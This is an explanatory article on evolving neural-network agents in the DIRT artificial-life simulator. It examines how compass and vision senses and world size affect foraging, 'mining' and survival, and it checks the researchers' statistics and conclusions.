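Suppose the parent then wanders onto the beach and dies of thirst, as agents without a compass did in the run described earlier. Its body and what it was carrying leave 1.2 units of biomass on the sand. If each unit produces 0.01 units of energy per step, the spot will produce 1.2 units of energy over the next 100 steps, which is more than the parent had at birth.

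### How much a mutation changes

The program adds a random amount to each of a child's weights, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03, so about two-thirds of the weights change by less than 0.03.

The total size of a mutation is the straight-line distance between the parent's weights and the child's, if each weight is one coordinate of a point. The squared change in one weight averages 0.03² = 0.0009. Over 22,465 weights, the squares add up to about 20.2, and the square root of that is about 4.5. In one line,

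0.03 × √22,465 ≈ 4.5.

These mutations are small compared with the founders' weights, which are set by Kaiming initialisation. In its standard form, this method gives a layer with n inputs random weights with a standard deviation of √(2/n), or about 0.18 for the 64-unit layers. A typical mutation changes each of these weights by about 0.03, a sixth of that scale, so the child still behaves much like its parent. Without selection, the changes would add up to 0.03 × √g per weight after g generations, and would be as large as the founder's own weights after about 35 generations.

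Most of a mutation does nothing useful. Suppose an agent would forage better if its weights moved in one particular direction. The part of the mutation along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.03, about 1/150 of the mutation's total size, and is just as likely to point the wrong way. The rest changes other things about the agent, for better or worse. It therefore takes a great many births for selection to find and keep improvements.

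Bejjani and colleagues store each weight as a 16-bit number to save memory, and they found that this required fairly large mutations. Between 1 and 2, the format can represent only values about 0.008 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than about 0.004.

They also tested other mutation sizes on a 256 × 256 beach, using agents with a compass, and ran each setting four times. They looked for mining, their term for trips from the water onto land to collect food and back. They counted mining as evolved when the free biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. For mutations with a standard deviation from 0.006 to about 0.079, mining evolved in at least three of the four runs. At 0.003, children were too similar to their parents for new behaviour to develop, and populations died out. Populations also died out at 0.3, where the typical change to a weight is larger than a typical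 founder's weight in the 64-unit layers, so a child inherits very little of what made its parent successful.

### The ecological game

Wang and colleagues describe this kind of world formally as a partially observable ecological game. "Partially observable" means that agents receive sensor readings rather than the full state of the world. The game consists of nine items, written

(I, Γ, S, ρ₀, A, Φ, T, Ω, O).

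| Symbol | General meaning | In the Harvard world |
|---|---|---|
| I | The identifiers that agents can have | A label for each agent |
| Γ | The population function, which lists the living agents and their parents | One parent for each agent born during the run |
| S | All possible states of the world | Every arrangement of rock, water, resources and agents |
| ρ₀ | The probability of each starting state | Randomly scattered biomass and energy |
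| A | The actions open to an agent | The nine actions, or eight without attacking |
| Φ | The traits an agent's body can have | Its colour |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the agents' actions and traits | The rules for water, feeding, damage, birth and death |
| Ω | All possible observations | Every combination of sensor readings |
| O | The probability of each observation in a given state | The sensors |

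Γ replaces both the reward function and the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less in a standard game. It allows a child to have any number of parents, who can contribute unequally to its inheritance, though each Harvard agent has only one parent.

In each step of a run, O determines what each agent senses, and the networks turn those readings into actions. T then updates the world, and Γ lists the agents now alive. Finally, a "breed function" creates a mutated network for each newborn, and the program discards the networks of the dead. The networks and the breed function belong to the population algorithm, so they aren't among the nine items.

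Wang and colleagues write that the world's rules supply "an implicit fitness function" by determining which agents survive and reproduce, although the game doesn't specify which outcomes are good.

### Size and speed

The smallest world is 64 × 64, or 4,096 cells, and the largest is 1024 × 1024, or about a million. The researchers started each world with one agent for every 32 cells, or 128 agents in the smallest and 32,768 in the largest. A run lasts two million steps unless the population dies out first.

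Bejjani and colleagues ran each world on a single Nvidia H100, a graphics processor built for AI. The largest beach runs at about 55 steps per second and takes about 10 hours. The largest ocean, where agents can see and attack, runs at about 40 steps per second and would take about 14 hours, but the researchers stopped those runs at 1.7 million steps because they had limited computing time. The oceans held about 63,000 agents on average, so agents chose actions more than 100 billion times in each run. The smallest world finishes in about 45 minutes. The largest has 256 times its area but takes less than 20 times as long, because the processor updates many cells and agents at once.

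Running an experiment twice with the same random seed doesn't reliably give the same result. The processor may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow over many steps until the two runs have different histories. The researchers therefore usually ran each experiment with four seeds and looked for patterns across them. John says the team is now working on worlds that spread over several processors.

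### What evolution could and could not change

Evolution could change the weights, the temperature and the agents' colour, which other agents could see if they had vision. The agents also changed the landscape by moving biomass.

The designers fixed everything else in advance: the sensors and their range, the available actions and the energy each one uses, how resources behave, how agents age, and how large mutations are. The network always has the same layers and no memory, so a lineage that would benefit from remembering its route cannot evolve the ability to do it. Reproduction did not have to evolve either. A founder with random weights can have a child if it happens to eat enough and then select the reproduction action.

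Many of these limits come from the experiment rather than from DIRT itself. DIRT lets agents differ in speed, attack strength and eyesight, and Wang and colleagues let users set the penalties that come with these advantages. These settings affect which behaviour evolves. When Bejjani and colleagues halved attack damage, for example, the agents attacked less often.

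## What do agents evolve to do when they are given better senses?

Bejjani and colleagues tested two senses, a compass and vision, by running the same kind of world with and without each. They tested the compass in worlds with land and water, where agents could not attack, and looked for mining. They tested vision in the open ocean, where agents could attack and never had to travel for water, and measured how the agents fed and fought.

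### How agents on a beach discovered mining

On the beach, food starts out on both sides of the shoreline but water on only one. Every founder on dry land died of thirst within 5,000 steps, while the founders in the sea multiplied quickly by eating the untouched food there. In the run described earlier, in which agents had no compass, their descendants then strayed ashore and died there until too little biomass was left in the sea to support a population.

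Selection favors agents that turn back at the shoreline, because it removes those that stray, but turning back is hard without a compass. An agent that has just stepped ashore can sense that its cell is dry, but not which way the sea is. The sea is directly behind it, so it could return by turning clockwise twice and stepping forward. But its network has no memory, and its sensor readings are almost the same after one turn as after two, so it can't count its turns.

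Suppose it turns clockwise with probability q at each step and otherwise moves forward. Its first move takes it back to the sea only if it has made 2, 6, 10 or some later number of turns in that series, which has a probability of

(1 − q)(q² + q⁶ + q¹⁰ + …) = q²(1 − q) / (1 − q⁴).

This is 13% when q is 0.5 and 24% when q is 0.9, and never reaches 25%. An agent with a compass can keep turning until it faces the sea.

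In a second run on a beach of the same size (256 × 256 cells), the agents had a compass. As in the first run, the population shrank at first and biomass built up on land. But some agents used the compass to drift into the corners of the world, where they were safer. Around step 150,000, some became the first miners, agents that walked inland, ate and returned to the water. Bejjani and colleagues write that the miners had cleared the entire beach by step 200,000, although they recorded that land biomass fell by only 35% to 49% in their four runs at this size. The population then stayed largely stable until the run ended at two million steps.

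On a 512 × 512 beach, mining evolved in all four runs with a compass, starting between steps 30,000 and 105,000, and all four populations survived. Mining evolved in none of the four runs without a compass, and those populations all died out between steps 280,000 and 1,085,000. If the compass made no difference, the chance that the four populations that evolved mining would be exactly the four with a compass is 1 in 70.

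A larger set of 192 beach runs, half of them with a compass, supports this result. The runs used two world sizes, and Bejjani and colleagues adjusted for world size in their analysis. Among populations that had not yet evolved mining, those with a compass began mining at about 35 times the rate of those without (95% confidence interval 14 to 89) and died out at about 3% of the rate of those without.

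The test for mining measures free biomass on land, which falls whenever agents eat it, whether they carry it back to the water or stay where they are. On the beach, however, agents that stay on land die of thirst and drop what they have eaten, so a lasting fall suggests round trips. The researchers also saw such trips when they watched the runs.

### Landscapes with and without an easy way back

Bejjani and colleagues repeated the comparison in four other 512 × 512 landscapes: an island, an isthmus (a strip of land with water on both sides), a channel (a strip of water between two areas of land), and a lake. The table also shows how many of an agent's four possible headings lead straight from land to water, based on the shape of each landscape. Each result comes from four runs.

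| Landscape | Headings that lead to water | Does one heading work everywhere on land? | With a compass | Without a compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 1 | Yes | 4 mined, 0 died out | 0 mined, 4 died out |
| Island | 4 | Yes | 4 mined, 0 died out | 3 mined, 1 died out |
| Isthmus | 2 | Yes | 4 mined, 0 died out | 1 mined, 3 died out |
| Channel | 1 | No | 3 mined, 1 died out | 0 mined, 4 died out |
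| Lake | 1 or none | No | 2 mined, 2 died out | 2 mined, 4 died out |

The compass worked best where one heading always leads back to water. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that agents found the island and isthmus easier because walking straight east or straight west always takes them to water there. No single heading works for the channel or the lake. In a channel, an agent has to walk east from the west bank and west from the east bank, but it can't sense which bank it is on. A lineage could avoid the problem by keeping to one bank, which may be how three of the channel populations managed to mine. Around a lake, there are also places from which no straight path leads to water.

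Agents without a compass did best on the island, where walking straight in any direction leads to the sea. Even there, the first wave of mining removed far more of the free biomass on land when agents had a compass: 94% to 95%, compared with 31% to 47% in the three runs that evolved mining without one. The island didn't stay clear for good. In one run, trips inland later became harder, agents died before they could get back, and a wall of biomass built up again until their descendants evolved to mine that too.

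The lake fits this pattern less well. Two populations there evolved mining without a compass, at around steps 70,000 and 75,000, so the compass isn't strictly necessary for mining to evolve. Mining also doesn't guarantee survival, since both populations died out after more than a million steps.

A compass may even do harm at first, though only three populations died out with one, which is too few to tell. The two in the lake were gone by step 45,000, while the four that died out there without a compass lasted at least 125,000 steps. In the channel, the one failure with a compass also came earlier than any failure without one. Perhaps a compass helps an unskilled lineage walk steadily in one direction, out of a lake and onto dry land.

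### What agents do with vision

In the ocean, every cell has water, so agents mainly have to find biomass and energy and avoid attacks. Bejjani and colleagues compared blind agents with agents that could see a 7 × 7 area around them. Both kinds had a compass. The table gives averages over four runs with each kind of agent in a 512 × 512 ocean.

| | With vision | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 16,345 | 7,323 |
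| Share of the world's biomass inside agents | 37% | 19% |
| Share of actions spent moving | 26% | 42% |
| Share of actions spent eating | 53% | 40% |
| Share of actions spent attacking | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Agents killed per attack | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Agents with vision moved less, ate more and formed populations more than twice as large as those of blind agents. We would expect this if they had evolved to walk to food they could see, while blind agents had to step into a cell to find out whether it held any. Vision did not help the founders, because their weights were random, so their descendants had to evolve a use for it.

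With vision, the results also varied much less between runs. The four populations with vision averaged between 16,200 and 16,560 agents, and the four blind ones between 5,448 and 10,354. Bejjani and colleagues had not expected vision to make populations so stable.

The first two rows of the table are not separate evidence, because a population can only grow by taking up more biomass. The blind agents' low share may have another cause besides slow searching. During the runs, the researchers saw blind agents gather in the corners of the world and explore the rest of the ocean much less. So although blind agents spent more of their actions moving, they covered less ground as a population and left food uneaten in the open water.

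A more direct test would be to take evolved agents out of the ocean and measure how quickly each one walks to a piece of food. Wang and colleagues built tools for such tests into DIRT. The comparison here uses population averages, which show that vision helps but not exactly what an agent does when food comes into view.

### Why kill rates are a poor measure of skill

Agents with vision attacked a third as often as blind agents and killed twice as many agents per attack. Bejjani and colleagues see this as a sign that the agents with vision evolved specialised predation, but warn that other factors affect the kill rate.

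The main one is crowding. A single attack hits all nine cells of a 3 × 3 square, so an agent in a crowd can kill without aiming. Suppose that agents are spread evenly over the ocean and attack at random. The expected number of victims per attack is nine times the number of agents per cell:

- with vision, 9 × 16,345 / 262,144 ≈ 0.56;
- blind, 9 × 7,323 / 262,144 ≈ 0.25.

Most of the difference in kill rates would therefore appear even if no agent aimed, because the population with vision is larger. Agents with vision made about 1.3 times as many kills per attack as estimated without aiming, and blind agents made about 1.5 times as many.

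The estimate is rough because neither population is spread evenly. Blind agents form clusters, where even random attacks kill more agents. These clusters almost never appear in runs with vision, perhaps because agents that can see evolve to avoid one another. If so, a random attack in those runs would kill fewer than 0.56 agents on average, and the sighted agents' aim would be better than estimated.

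In a smaller ocean of 128 × 128 cells, blind agents killed more agents per attack than agents with vision did (0.85 compared with 0.78). In one run, the blind agents averaged 1.03 kills per attack, which is possible only because one attack can hit several agents. They could not see their victims, so their higher kill rate is more likely due to crowding than skill.

Better senses went with less killing overall. Multiplying how often agents attack by how many they kill gives a rough killing rate for each ocean. At 512 × 512, agents with vision killed about 1.1 others per hundred steps, and blind agents about 1.7. Since every killing has a victim, an agent with vision could expect to live about 90 steps before another agent killed it, and a blind agent about 60.

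Kills per attack also don't show whether the attacker benefits, since another agent may reach the victim's supplies first. An agent that kills its neighbours might gain food, or only space and less competition. To call this predation in the strict sense, researchers would have to track how often attackers eat what their victims drop.

There is better evidence that attacking evolves because it benefits the attacker. In a 256 × 256 ocean, Bejjani and colleagues reduced the damage of an attack from 10 health points to 5, and then to 2.5. An attack at half strength still kills a newborn but may only wound an adult. This alone would reduce the number of kills per attack, but it doesn't explain why the agents also attacked much less often. They moved and ate more, and their populations grew. Lowering the damage further to 2.5 points added little to these effects.

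In a related test, agents with vision attacked less often and moved slightly more when newborns were weaker and healing was slower. The researchers suggest that a weak newborn must first focus on finding food so it can grow to full health.

### How far an agent needs to see

Seeing more of the world helps agents only up to a point. Bejjani and colleagues varied how many cells agents could see in the 512 × 512 ocean and where those cells were. The visible area was either centred on the agent or shifted forward, with the same number of cells but none behind the agent, so that it saw further ahead. Their averages exclude the first 500,000 steps, when the populations were still settling.

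| Size of the picture | Agents when they see all around | Agents when they see only in front |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | 7,212 | 7,212 |
| 3 × 3 | 10,308 | 13,863 |
| 7 × 7 | 16,739 | 15,255 |
| 9 × 9 | 16,744 | 15,211 |

Widening an agent's view from 7 × 7 to 9 × 9 adds 32 cells, but the population grew by only five agents, far less than the usual difference between runs. Bejjani and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of memory. An agent that sees distant food can't remember it and plan a route to it. It only chooses its next action, and a cell four steps away rarely changes which action is best.

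The paper describes 3 × 3 vision as largely similar to blindness. This is fair for agents that see all around, since their average population is closer to that of blind agents and the runs differ widely. It is less fair for forward-facing 3 × 3 vision, which brings about 70% of the population gain from 7 × 7 vision that covers all sides. With so few cells, seeing one cell further ahead seems to help more than seeing behind. With larger fields of view, seeing all around helps more, possibly because it covers more of the nearby cells, which matter most for the agent's next action.

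### Using a sense and evolving one

A lineage of Harvard agents could evolve to use or ignore its compass, but a blind agent could not have a child with slight vision, because the researchers decided which senses the agents had.

In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) let the eyes themselves evolve. The simulated agents started with one eye that had a single photoreceptor (a cell that detects light, represented here by one pixel). Mutations could add eyes and photoreceptors or move the eyes around the body. In separate experiments, mutations could also change the pupil and the material that bends light.

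Their method is almost the reverse of the Harvard one, in which children inherit a network and all have the same senses. Here, children inherit the design of their eyes, but each agent's network starts from scratch and learns to use those eyes through up to a million steps of reinforcement learning. The program then scores the trained agent's performance. A search algorithm uses the scores from 16 agents to produce the next generation's designs. The process usually runs for 50 to 100 generations.

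Agents evolved different eyes for different tasks. In one task, an agent had to move through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. Its early descendants had many eyes with one photoreceptor each, like an insect's compound eye. The final ones had seven eyes spread widely around the body, each with four photoreceptors. In another task, an agent had to tell food from poison when the two differed only in how the pattern on their surface was rotated. Here agents evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 photoreceptors each, which gave them a narrower but sharper view. Tiwary and colleagues repeated the evolution five times with different random seeds.

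They then kept the number and placement of the eyes from the food task fixed and studied how the eyes form an image. At first, only the size of the pupil could change. A narrower pupil gives a sharper but darker image, and halving its radius cuts the light to a quarter. The eyes evolved towards pinholes, and performance stopped improving.

After 30 generations, the researchers allowed the shape and strength of the light-bending material to mutate as well. Performance fell at first, because most random shapes scatter light. By around generation 50, the material had become slightly convex, and it later developed into a lens behind a wide pupil, which gave the eye a sharp image and plenty of light at once. The eyes overcame the trade-off between sharpness and light only after the researchers allowed a new kind of mutation, whereas the Harvard agents cannot overcome the limits of their sensors.

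A third set of experiments varied how sharp the eyes were and how large the network was. Larger networks improved performance only if the eyes became sharper too, since no network could recover detail that a blurred eye had missed. Giving the agent several recent images partly made up for a smaller network. This may help explain why 9 × 9 vision didn't help the Harvard agents. They received more information, but their networks had no memory, so they couldn't use it later. The comparison is loose, because their view became wider, not sharper.

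### Did the evolving eyes have a task?

The agents had a set task. In the food experiment, an agent was rewarded for moving towards the food, gained one point for reaching it, and lost one point for touching poison or a wall. Selection between generations used almost the same formula with larger numbers. Lund University's press release about the work, *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision*, states that the digital creatures "weren't given any instructions". That is true of the eyes, since nobody scored an agent for having a lens or for where its eyes were.

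Each agent also lived alone in its world. It could not starve, compete for food or leave biomass behind, and the search algorithm, rather than the agent's survival, determined which designs to keep. Tiwary and colleagues suggest that the simulation could be extended with predators and prey that evolve together. It is still closer to biology than older simulations because it includes how creatures learn about their world and what vision contributes to that learning. Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist outside the project, praises this feature in MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved?*

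Neither experiment shows better senses evolving from survival alone. The Harvard agents evolved new uses for their senses under pressure to survive, but the senses themselves were fixed. In *What if eye...?*, agents evolved new eyes under pressure to score well. A researcher could test whether survival is enough in DIRT, which already allows eyesight to differ between agents, by making the size of the field of view heritable and having a wider view use more energy or biomass. Judging by the vision tests, memoryless agents in the present ocean would probably not evolve to see much further than three cells, because even a small increase in energy or biomass use would outweigh the benefit of a 9 × 9 view.

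## What does a larger world change?

In Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson's theory of island biogeography, large islands keep more species than small ones, partly because their populations are larger and die out less often. Wang and colleagues cite this work to explain why they built DIRT, a simulator that can hold a physically large world. DIRT can hold more than 100,000 agents at once. Two other simulators in their comparison also let agents be born and die without an objective, but one holds around ten agents at once and the other hundreds.

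Bejjani and colleagues used that capacity to run the same beach at five sizes, always with one founder for every 32 cells.

### The beach at five sizes

The table covers four runs at each world size, all with agents that have a compass. The last two columns give averages for the runs in which agents evolved mining, which means travelling inland for food and back to the water.

| World | Founders | Mined | Died out | Step at which mining began | First fall in free biomass on land |
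|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 56,000 | 14% |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 58,000 | 20% |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 85,000 | 45% |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 58,000 | 58% |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 40,000 | 82% |

One population in the smallest world mined and later died out, so it appears in both columns. For the largest world, the table gives an average starting step of 56,000, where Bejjani and colleagues print 34,000. Their four runs in that world began mining at steps 35,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 90,000, which average about 56,000. Their other averages match their data. With this correction, mining did not begin noticeably earlier in the largest world than in one a quarter of its area.

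All twelve populations in the three larger world sizes evolved mining, compared with five of the eight in the two smaller sizes. If size made no difference, all three failures would fall in the smaller worlds about one time in twenty. The evidence on extinction is somewhat stronger, because all four extinctions were in the smaller worlds, which would happen by chance about one time in seventy.

Biomass falls by a smaller percentage in larger worlds, but agents there may have mined more in total. An agent can walk only so far inland before it runs out of water, and that distance covers most of the land on a small beach but only a strip along the shore on a large one. If the amount of food on land grows in proportion to a world's area, a 14% fall in the largest world is about 45 times as much food as an 82% fall in the smallest.

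The test for mining is therefore harder to pass in a large world. It requires free biomass on land to fall by at least 10%, and in the largest world it fell by only 11% to 16%. With a threshold of 17%, no run in the largest world would have passed, while every run that mined in the three smaller sizes still would have. A fairer comparison across sizes would count each agent's round trips.

### Does any behaviour need a large world?

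According to the abstract, some behaviours "appear only in sufficiently large environments and populations". Mining is not one of them for agents with a compass, although world size did affect how reliably it evolved. One population in a 64 × 64 world began mining around step 10,000, earlier than in any other run in the table, and survived to the end.

The statement fits agents without a compass better. In the main beach experiments, Bejjani and colleagues ran 20 such populations, and only one evolved mining. That population lived in the largest world, began mining around step 275,000 and reduced the biomass on land by 12%. But mining without a compass also evolved once on a 256 × 256 beach, in a separate test with 8,192 founders, and on the 512 × 512 island described earlier. Here too, a large world may make a rare event more likely.

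Large worlds have room for patterns that a small one can't hold. In one 1024 × 1024 run, agents with a compass first died along the shore and then learned to clear the beach of their ancestors' biomass. Biomass later built up again at the two ends of the beach, and separate groups of agents evolved to mine those deposits. A 64 × 64 beach has little space for several groups with separate histories. But each miner still makes the same kind of trip, so the groups add variety across the landscape rather than a more demanding skill.

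### Why vision matters more in a large ocean

In the ocean experiments, however, the benefit of a sense seems to grow with the size of the world. The table gives the average populations that Bejjani and colleagues recorded and the agents per thousand cells calculated from them.

| Ocean | Agents with vision | Blind agents | Ratio | With vision, per thousand cells | Blind, per thousand cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
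| 1024 × 1024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 2.8 | 60 | 22 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 2.2 | 62 | 28 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 1.7 | 64 | 38 |
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 1.3 | 67 | 52 |

The researchers suggest that vision offers an increasing advantage in larger environments. The ratio does increase with world size, because blind agents do worse in larger worlds. The last two columns show that blind agents are less than half as dense in the largest ocean as in the smallest, while agents with vision are only slightly sparser. These figures give no evidence that agents with vision become better at using it.

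Blind agents tend to gather in the corners. A larger square ocean still has only four corners, so more of it lies far from any of them. From the smallest ocean to the largest, the area grows 64-fold but the blind population grows only 27-fold.

The attack figures follow the same pattern. Agents with vision kill between 0.73 and 0.78 others per attack at every ocean size. Blind agents kill 0.85 per attack in the smallest ocean and 0.24 in the largest, where they are spread more thinly.

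Bejjani and colleagues also report that runs differ less from one another in larger worlds. For blind agents, this is clear only in the largest ocean (1024 × 1024), where the gap between the highest and lowest average population is 21% of the mean, compared with about 65% at the three smaller sizes. For agents with vision, the gap narrows from 8% of the mean at 128 × 128 to 2% at 512 × 512, but widens to 11% in the largest ocean. One population there averaged 58,354 agents and spent 40% of its actions moving, while the other three averaged about 65,000 agents each and spent 26%.

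### Measuring the effect on 192 runs

Four runs per size are too few for a precise estimate. The 192 beach runs from the earlier discussion of the compass give a better one. For each kind of agent, 64 runs used a 128 × 128 world and 32 used a 512 × 512 world. The researchers analysed the runs with methods that medical statisticians use to study how long patients survive.

The analysis estimates a hazard, which is the rate at which an event happens among populations it hasn't yet happened to, and a hazard ratio compares that rate in two groups. For extinction, the ratio for large worlds against small ones is 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.07. If 50 of every 1,000 surviving populations in small worlds died out over some period, about 2 of every 1,000 would die out in large ones. For mining, the ratio is 6.07, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.61 to 10.20. If 10 of every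 1,000 populations not yet mining in small worlds began over that period, about 61 of every 1,000 would begin in large ones.

The researchers fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which here has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × a^s × b^c.

h₀(t) is the rate at time t in a small world without a compass. The exponent s is 1 for a large world and 0 for a small one, and c does the same for the compass. For extinction, a is 0.04 and b is 0.03, so the model puts the rate in a large world with a compass at 0.0012 times the rate in a small world without one. The model assumes that size changes the rate by the same factor at every point in a run, and by the same factor with and without a compass. The size of the effect leaves little doubt that it is real, but the exact ratio depends on those assumptions.

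Another weakness of the mining ratio is that many populations in small worlds died out early, and a dead population can't mine. The researchers treat runs with no event by two million steps as censored, meaning they know only that the event had not happened by then. If they counted dead populations as still waiting to mine until that point, mining in small worlds would look slower than it was among populations that were still alive.

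Their account of the timing is also inconsistent. In the main text they write that mining "is more frequent and happens sooner at smaller grid sizes", but in the next sentence and in the appendix they report much faster discovery in larger worlds. The first statement is probably a slip, since a hazard ratio of 6 also means that mining came sooner in larger worlds. The average starting steps in the beach table can't show which is right, because they leave out every population that never mined. A population in a small world that would have needed 300,000 steps to evolve mining is likely to die out first, so the successes in small worlds tend to be early.

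A rough calculation shows how the two ratios together make mining much more reliable in a large world. Suppose that mining and extinction happen at constant rates m and x, and that whichever comes first decides the outcome. The chance that mining comes first is m / (m + x). If the two rates are equal in a small world, that chance is 50%. In a large world, where mining is 6.07 times as fast and extinction 0.04 times as fast, it is 6.07 / (6.07 + 0.04), or about 99%. Most small worlds could therefore fail even if mining is no harder for an individual agent there.

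### Mutants, buffers and slow takeovers

The simplest proposed cause is that a larger population has more children, so more mutations occur. Suppose a mutation that makes a lineage start mining occurs once in a million births. It would take a million steps on average to appear in a world with one birth per step, but 62,500 in a world with sixteen.

A larger population is also "less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on", as Aaron Walsman told John. If a bad stretch kills each agent with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, a population of 20 dies out about 12% of the time, and a population of 320 almost never does. Size protects a population less when every agent suffers from the same problem, such as biomass draining out of the sea onto the land, because the deaths are then no longer independent.

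The third proposed cause is that a successful variant takes longer to spread across a large world. A child appears next to its parent, so a lineage can advance only as fast as its members walk and breed. If it advances one cell every ten steps, it crosses a 128 × 128 world in about 1,300 steps and a 1024 × 1024 world in about 10,000. This delay can help when the variant is harmful in the long run. For example, a lineage that eats quickly but often strays ashore might take over a small sea before the loss of biomass makes it collapse. In a large sea, other lineages may still be living far away when that happens. John describes such mutations as one reason useful behaviour sometimes emerged in small worlds and then disappeared.

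Any increase in population would produce more mutants and a better buffer, but slow takeovers need physical distance. The evidence for slow takeovers is indirect, because the researchers tracked populations, actions and resources rather than how much the agents' networks differed.

### Changing the population without changing the map

One test on a 256 × 256 beach varied only the number of founders, from 128 to 8,192. For agents with a compass, the number of founders had no significant effect, and mining evolved in at least three of four runs at every starting population.

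Population size may still matter. Within 50,000 steps, all the populations had reached similar sizes, because the world's resources limit how many agents it can sustain (its carrying capacity). Runs that began with 128 agents later reached an average maximum of 3,178, and those that began with 8,192 reached 4,026. A 64-fold difference at the start had shrunk to a difference of about a quarter. The test shows that mining doesn't depend on a founder with unusually good random weights, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a population stays larger throughout a run.

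Changing the food supply tests that better. The researchers varied the share of cells that held biomass at the start, again on a 256 × 256 beach. Among the runs that survived, the average maximum population rose with it:

| Share of cells with biomass at the start | Average maximum population |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1,608 |
| 1/8 | 2,466 |
| 1/4 (main experiments) | 3,786 |
| 1/2 | 5,353 |

With more biomass, mining evolved more consistently and fewer populations died out. The rate at which biomass produces energy also had a large effect, and mining evolved consistently at rates of 0.0003 and above. The main experiments used 0.01, more than thirty times that minimum, so their results don't depend on a barely sufficient food supply.

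Because the map stayed the same size, these runs suggest that part of a larger world's effect comes from its larger population. But more biomass also puts more food within easy reach and makes trips inland more rewarding. To separate these effects, researchers could give a world more food while capping the number of agents.

### Networks that failed in the smaller world

The effect of a larger world also depends on the agents' networks. On a 256 × 256 beach, halving or doubling the width of the standard network's two layers made little or no difference. Changing the number of layers mattered more. All four populations with one layer of 32 units died out, as did two of the four with three layers of 128 units.

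On a 512 × 512 beach, both kinds of network mined consistently, and all the populations with three-layer networks survived. The smallest network has 8,129 weights, about a third as many as the standard one, but its success in this larger world shows that these are enough to represent the behaviour. It failed in the smaller world because the smaller populations there did not find suitable weights in time.

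The researchers suggest that a small network struggles because it has fewer settings that work, while a large one, here with 77,825 weights, struggles because it has far more settings to search. A larger world gives evolution more attempts in both cases, so it can make up for a poorly chosen network. This matters to a designer who doesn't know in advance what network a behaviour needs.

### Is a large world just many small ones?

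If a large world helps only by providing more attempts, many small worlds should give the same result. The Harvard team tried to rule this out by dividing the same total area in three ways: 4 worlds of 512 × 512 cells, 16 of 256 × 256 and 64 of 128 × 128. Each set contained about a million cells and started with 32,768 agents in all.

They wanted to rule out self-averaging, an idea from statistical physics. Random fluctuations in a system of N independent parts shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so one large system behaves like the average of many small ones. They reasoned that if this were the only effect of a large beach, the share of runs with mining should be about the same however they divided the area.

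Agents with a compass evolved mining in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but did so unreliably in the smallest, where many populations died out. Agents without a compass never mined at any of the three sizes. The researchers conclude that larger worlds change the ecology as well as reducing the effects of chance.

The result doesn't support that conclusion, because independent small worlds would produce the same pattern. If you toss 64 coins, about half come up heads. If you then divide them into four groups of 16 and count a group as a success when it has at least one head, almost certainly all four groups succeed. The success rate is higher for groups than for single coins, even though grouping didn't change the coins.

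To apply this to the beach, we need the success rate of small worlds with a compass, which the 192 runs suggest is about one half. Mining evolved in 68 of those runs. If it evolved in all 32 large worlds with a compass, as it did in all 4 in the main experiment, then it evolved in at most 36 of the 64 small worlds with a compass, or 56%.

Suppose, then, that each 128 × 128 patch succeeds half the time and has no contact with the others. A 512 × 512 world has the area of 16 patches, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

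1 − 0.5¹⁶ ≈ 0.99998.

A medium world, at 256 × 256, has the area of four 128 × 128 worlds. If mining had an independent 0.5 chance of evolving in each of those four, the chance of it evolving in at least one would be 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, or 15 in 16. Mining evolved in exactly that share of medium worlds.

One successful patch would not always be enough, because mining counts only when it clears 10% of the land biomass in the whole world. Each of the 16 patches in a 512 × 512 world holds only about 6% of that biomass, so mining has to spread or begin in several places. If each successful patch clears 58% of its own biomass, as the small worlds did on average, three must succeed at around the same time. The chance that at least three succeed is still 99.8%, but the chance that they do so at around the same time could be lower, since biomass may still be building up in some patches while agents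 clear others.

The calculation also overestimates the chances of success by treating every patch as a beach. If a 512 × 512 beach is divided into 16 squares, only the four along the shoreline contain both land and sea. Four chances give a 94% probability of at least one success. A 256 × 256 beach has only two such squares, which lowers its expected success rate to 75%, or 12 runs in 16. The observed 15 would then be somewhat lucky, since the probability of 15 or more is about 6%.

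The hazard ratio for mining fits scaling with shoreline length better than scaling with area. If every stretch of shoreline had the same chance of starting a mining lineage at each step, mining would start at four times the rate in a world four times as wide. If every cell had the same chance, it would start at sixteen times the rate. The measured ratio is about six, and its confidence interval includes four but not sixteen.

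### Evidence that size does more

Populations without a compass provide better evidence for the researchers' view than the equal-area test does. In the four main runs at 128 × 128, Bejjani and colleagues recorded extinctions between steps 55,000 and 90,000. At 256 × 256, extinctions occurred between steps 110,000 and 185,000, and at 512 × 512, between 280,000 and 1,085,000. In the largest world, all four populations were still alive at two million steps, although only one had evolved mining.

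The longest-lived of sixteen separate small worlds might survive somewhat beyond step 90,000, but three of the four 512 × 512 populations lasted more than ten times as long. Something about a large connected beach protects agents that never learn to mine.

One possibility is that agents from one region repopulate another after its inhabitants die. Another is that a larger world has less shoreline relative to its sea. Biomass leaves the sea when agents cross the shoreline and die, and a beach that is twice as wide has twice the shoreline but four times the sea. Each unit of sea therefore loses biomass more slowly, and agents born far from land are less likely to reach it. A population could survive longer this way without being more skilled, which would give it more chances to discover mining.

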